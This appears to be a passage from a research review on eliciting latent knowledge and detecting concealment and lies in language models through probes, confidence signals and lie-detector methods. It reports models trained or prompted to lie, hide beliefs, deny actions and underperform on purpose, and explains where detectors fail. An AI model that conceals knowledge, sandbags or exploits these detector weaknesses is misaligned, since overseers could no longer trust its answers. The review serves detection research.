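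These are the most encouraging results for ELK so far, but the setup is favourable. Each model still had to work out the right answer whenever Alice's name appeared, and most of the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues trained every weight, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on hard questions, down from 76%.

### Using both signals

If a probe points to a different answer from the one the model gave, the model could be concealing what it knows, it could have failed to retrieve the fact, or the probe could be wrong. Internal confidence might help to narrow this down, because a model should internally represent its answer as wrong if it is concealing the truth, but as right if it has made an honest mistake.

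The table shows what each combination suggests. "No answer" means the probe scores all the candidates similarly. Internal confidence is the model's confidence in the answer it gives or, if it declines to answer, in its ability to answer.

| Correctness probe favours | Internal confidence | The model | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer given | High | Answers | A sincere answer, which may still be wrong |
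| The answer given | Low | Answers | Knowledge that the model holds with doubt |
| Another answer | High | Answers | Sincere error; another prompt may bring out the better answer |
| Another answer | Low | Answers | Concealment, or a prompt that dictates the reply |
| No answer | High | Answers | Sincere error in the form of a confident guess |
| No answer | Low | Answers | Ignorance and a guess |
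| One answer | High | Declines | Concealment, or a rule against answering |
| One answer | Low | Declines | Poor elicitation |
| No answer | High | Declines | A rule against answering, or knowledge that the probe misses |
| No answer | Low | Declines | Ignorance |

Yang and Jia's experiments show why the second signal helps. When their models left uncorrected a wrong answer they had the knowledge to reject, the belief probe tended to mark it as right. A correctness probe alone might have made these errors look like concealment. A model can also seem to conceal an answer that its output scores reveal, as in Villuri and colleagues' miscalibrated case, so it makes sense to check the scores first.

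Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested the difference between concealment and ignorance directly, using a correctness signal and the model's reply. The method adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and computed the average hidden state at the right option minus that at the wrong ones. Each option j in a new question then gets a score rⱼ for how far its hidden state lies along this direction. The concealment score is

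D = maxⱼ rⱼ − r_given,

where r_given is the score of the option the model chose. If the options score 4, 1, 0 and 0 and the model chooses the one that scores 1, D is 3. If the model has no idea, the scores should be close together and D should be small.

Dingeto told eight models to answer questions wrongly. The highest-scoring option was correct for 70–87% of the questions they could answer and 28–40% of those they couldn't. Guessing would give 25%. In three models that had learned to underperform or had their abilities suppressed, D separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. Behavioural cues alone scored 0.65 to 0.86 and did slightly better than D on one model. Combining D with these cues raised the AUROC to 0.93 and 0.90 on the two models for which Dingeto reports the combined result.

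This is good evidence that a correctness signal can help to tell "won't answer" from "can't answer". However, Dingeto counted every wrong answer to a known question as concealment. *HACK* showed that a harmless change to the prompt can make a model answer such a question wrongly, and that mistake could also produce a high D. Internal confidence might distinguish concealment from mistakes, but Dingeto didn't measure it.

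A low D doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. After developers trained a model to forget a subject, the right option scored no higher on questions about that subject than on questions the model had never been able to answer. But earlier research found that light retraining can restore some of this knowledge.

### What concealment requires

A model can say one thing and represent another without deceiving anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and then denies having done so. This looks deceitful, but the system did not deny the trade in order to mislead anyone.

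Shkolnikov suggests checking whether the model's token scores favoured the false reply or whether random sampling produced it. A second check is whether the model favours a falsehood more when misleading the listener brings an advantage. A model that denies trades it made, but doesn't confess to trades it never made, shows this pattern. Even then, the aim of deceiving may have come from the prompt. A mismatch between the signals is therefore a reason to run such tests, but doesn't establish deception by itself.

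Concealment is also harder to detect when a model has learned it in training than when it has been instructed to conceal something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide a belief or habit and deny it when asked. One version believed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender. On lies that the base models told because of a prompt, three detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81–85%, averaged over lies and honest replies. On the trained lies, their median accuracies fell to 50–65%, and guessing would give 50%.

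A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%. Cooney and colleagues note that this figure is partly an artefact, because they had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed. Some check of this kind is hard to avoid, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex, and neither would be a lie. But showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on models whose lies they can already expose in some other way.

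Internal confidence could also mislead when a model is told to lie. Kumaran found that stated confidence partly tracks how readily a model commits to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A model told to lie may be fully committed to the lie. Its internal confidence would then be high, and the table would classify the lie as a sincere error.

### Where there is no hidden truth, or no way to check it

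If a model has learned a popular myth as fact, its correctness signal and its confidence can both favour the myth, and its reply then repeats the myth. In that case, the model has no unreported knowledge of the truth for any method to elicit. The same may be true of the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues described, which arise from real associations. Such errors are in the first row of the table, together with correct and confident answers.

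Human labels create a second difficulty. Suppose a probe is trained on medical statements labelled in 1970, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress, but the model has worked out from patient records that bacteria cause most of them. A probe that reported the model's belief (a direct translator) would favour bacteria, while one that predicted human judgements (a human simulator) would favour stress and match the labels. Training would therefore favour the human simulator, and the probe would show no gap even though the model knew more than its trainers.

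When people can't check the answers, they have no labels for training a correctness probe. They must train it on easier questions and hope that it also works on the harder ones. The 75% that Mallen and colleagues recovered is the best support here for that hope. But the researchers knew the answers to their hard questions, such as longer sums. Questions that nobody can answer may differ from easier ones in other ways.

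An advantage of internal confidence is that researchers can find it without knowing the right answers, by observing whether a model abstains, hedges or retracts. They could therefore identify answers that a model gives despite low internal confidence, even on questions they can't check, though they still wouldn't know which answer was right.

### Role-play and default beliefs

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through the ether, a substance that many physicists of his time believed in. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether playing a part also changes what the model represents as true. For 15 historical characters, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

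They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented a false claim as the model's own answer, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended it. Finally, they tested whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering another question. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

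| Training | Shift in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

*Emergent misalignment* is a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on bad material from a narrow domain, such as wrong medical advice. The shift of 0.28 in the last row is for statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, not for historical beliefs, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

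Light role-play seems to change what the model says much more than what it represents as true, and the model usually backs down when challenged. This pattern would fall in the same row of the table of combinations as concealment, although the model is only following the prompt. Deeper training makes playing a part harder to distinguish from holding a belief. The probe and the behavioural test agreed only weakly on individual statements, with an average correlation of 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief.

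von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, needed a standard for lying that would still apply when a model plays a part. They define its *default belief* as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked this by sampling five answers to each question. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies, by this definition, when it says that the Earth is flat, even though the character believes it.

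The dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as an assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts. A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the system prompt that assigned the character, so another test placed both answers after the same character prompt. A further test compared correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, when the model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two replies were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and five of the ten probes.

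| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements in a chat, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

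An AUROC of 0.14 means that the probe usually rated the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. In most training data, honest answers also follow instructions, so a probe can learn to detect obedience instead of truth. To avoid this, von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on additional questions where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer, and labelled the replies by whether they were factually correct. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising after that training, so the 0.98 it scored with a shared character prompt is better evidence, since its training data contained no characters.

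There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 with a shared character prompt.

The first row is also relevant to the role-play study, because Sturgeon and colleagues trained a similar probe on plain statements. Their probe still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format (0.92), but they didn't run that check with a character who denies the facts. The small shifts they found under light role-play may therefore partly reflect the limits of the probe.

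The default-belief test is also limited. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the default belief always matched the accepted facts, and their best probe could be detecting either one. Telling them apart would require questions on which the model sincerely holds a misconception.

### Probes that seem to lose the truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can score below chance on a model trained to deceive because of how the probe was trained, rather than because the model has hidden or lost the truth. In the paper's simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

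A probe trained only on conversations with allies learns from cases where the true value and the required answer are always the same. The labels can't determine which of the two it detects. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. This is far from random, since it is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth on the same hidden states.

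Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and trained a separate ally-only probe for each. On conversations with rivals, these probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe, trained on another prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. On the prompt where the retrained probe scored 0.080, the unchanged probe scored 0.986. Both were perfect on conversations with allies, so checking them on honest conversations couldn't have shown which one to trust.

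A correctness probe trained only on honest behaviour may track the reply the model is about to give rather than whether an answer is correct. It would then score whatever a lying model says as likely to be correct, so the lie would look like a sincere answer when the signals are combined.

Jayabahu's remedy was to add labelled lies to the probe's training data, but people may not have any if they haven't yet caught the model lying. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the value stated in the prompt. When the model had to infer the value by comparing two numbers, a probe could still recover it in the deeper layers, but none of the models tested on this version lied reliably. Steering along the better probe's direction made the reward-trained Gemma truthful in at most 2 of 1,000 cases, so there was little sign that the model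 used that direction, even though the value could be read from it.

### A reported success

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from combining several of these tools. The method uses sparse autoencoders to find features linked to the right answer, keeps those that make the answer more likely when strengthened, and steers the model with them. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, 6.2 percentage points higher than CCS and 9.1 higher than a linear probe. It also reports that the method found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's own reply was wrong or evasive.

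The method's formulas use the right answer at every stage. They select features by comparing the right answer with the others. They then choose the layer where copying in a hidden state from a prompt that contains the right answer helps most, and keep the features that raise that answer's probability. If steering with those features makes the model give the right answer, that mainly shows that steering can push a model towards a chosen answer. Park and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run the same procedure with a wrong answer in place of the right one.

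Their definition of latent knowledge is also too broad. It requires only that some direction at some layer score the right answer above the others. With four candidate answers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, there is almost always a direction that scores any given candidate highest, even a wrong one, so the model would count as knowing the answer to nearly every question.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The published results on the six tests average 83.4% for MechELK, 74.0% for CCS and 68.4% for the linear probe, but Park and colleagues report averages of 84.7%, 78.5% and 75.6%. They also describe a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a reduction of 34%, when it is 55%. The largest gains come from a set of 400 deception scenarios that they compiled themselves. The work adds little to the case for ELK until someone repeats it without giving the method the answers.

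A fairer test requires the method to find something it wasn't given. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that read the hidden states recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs.
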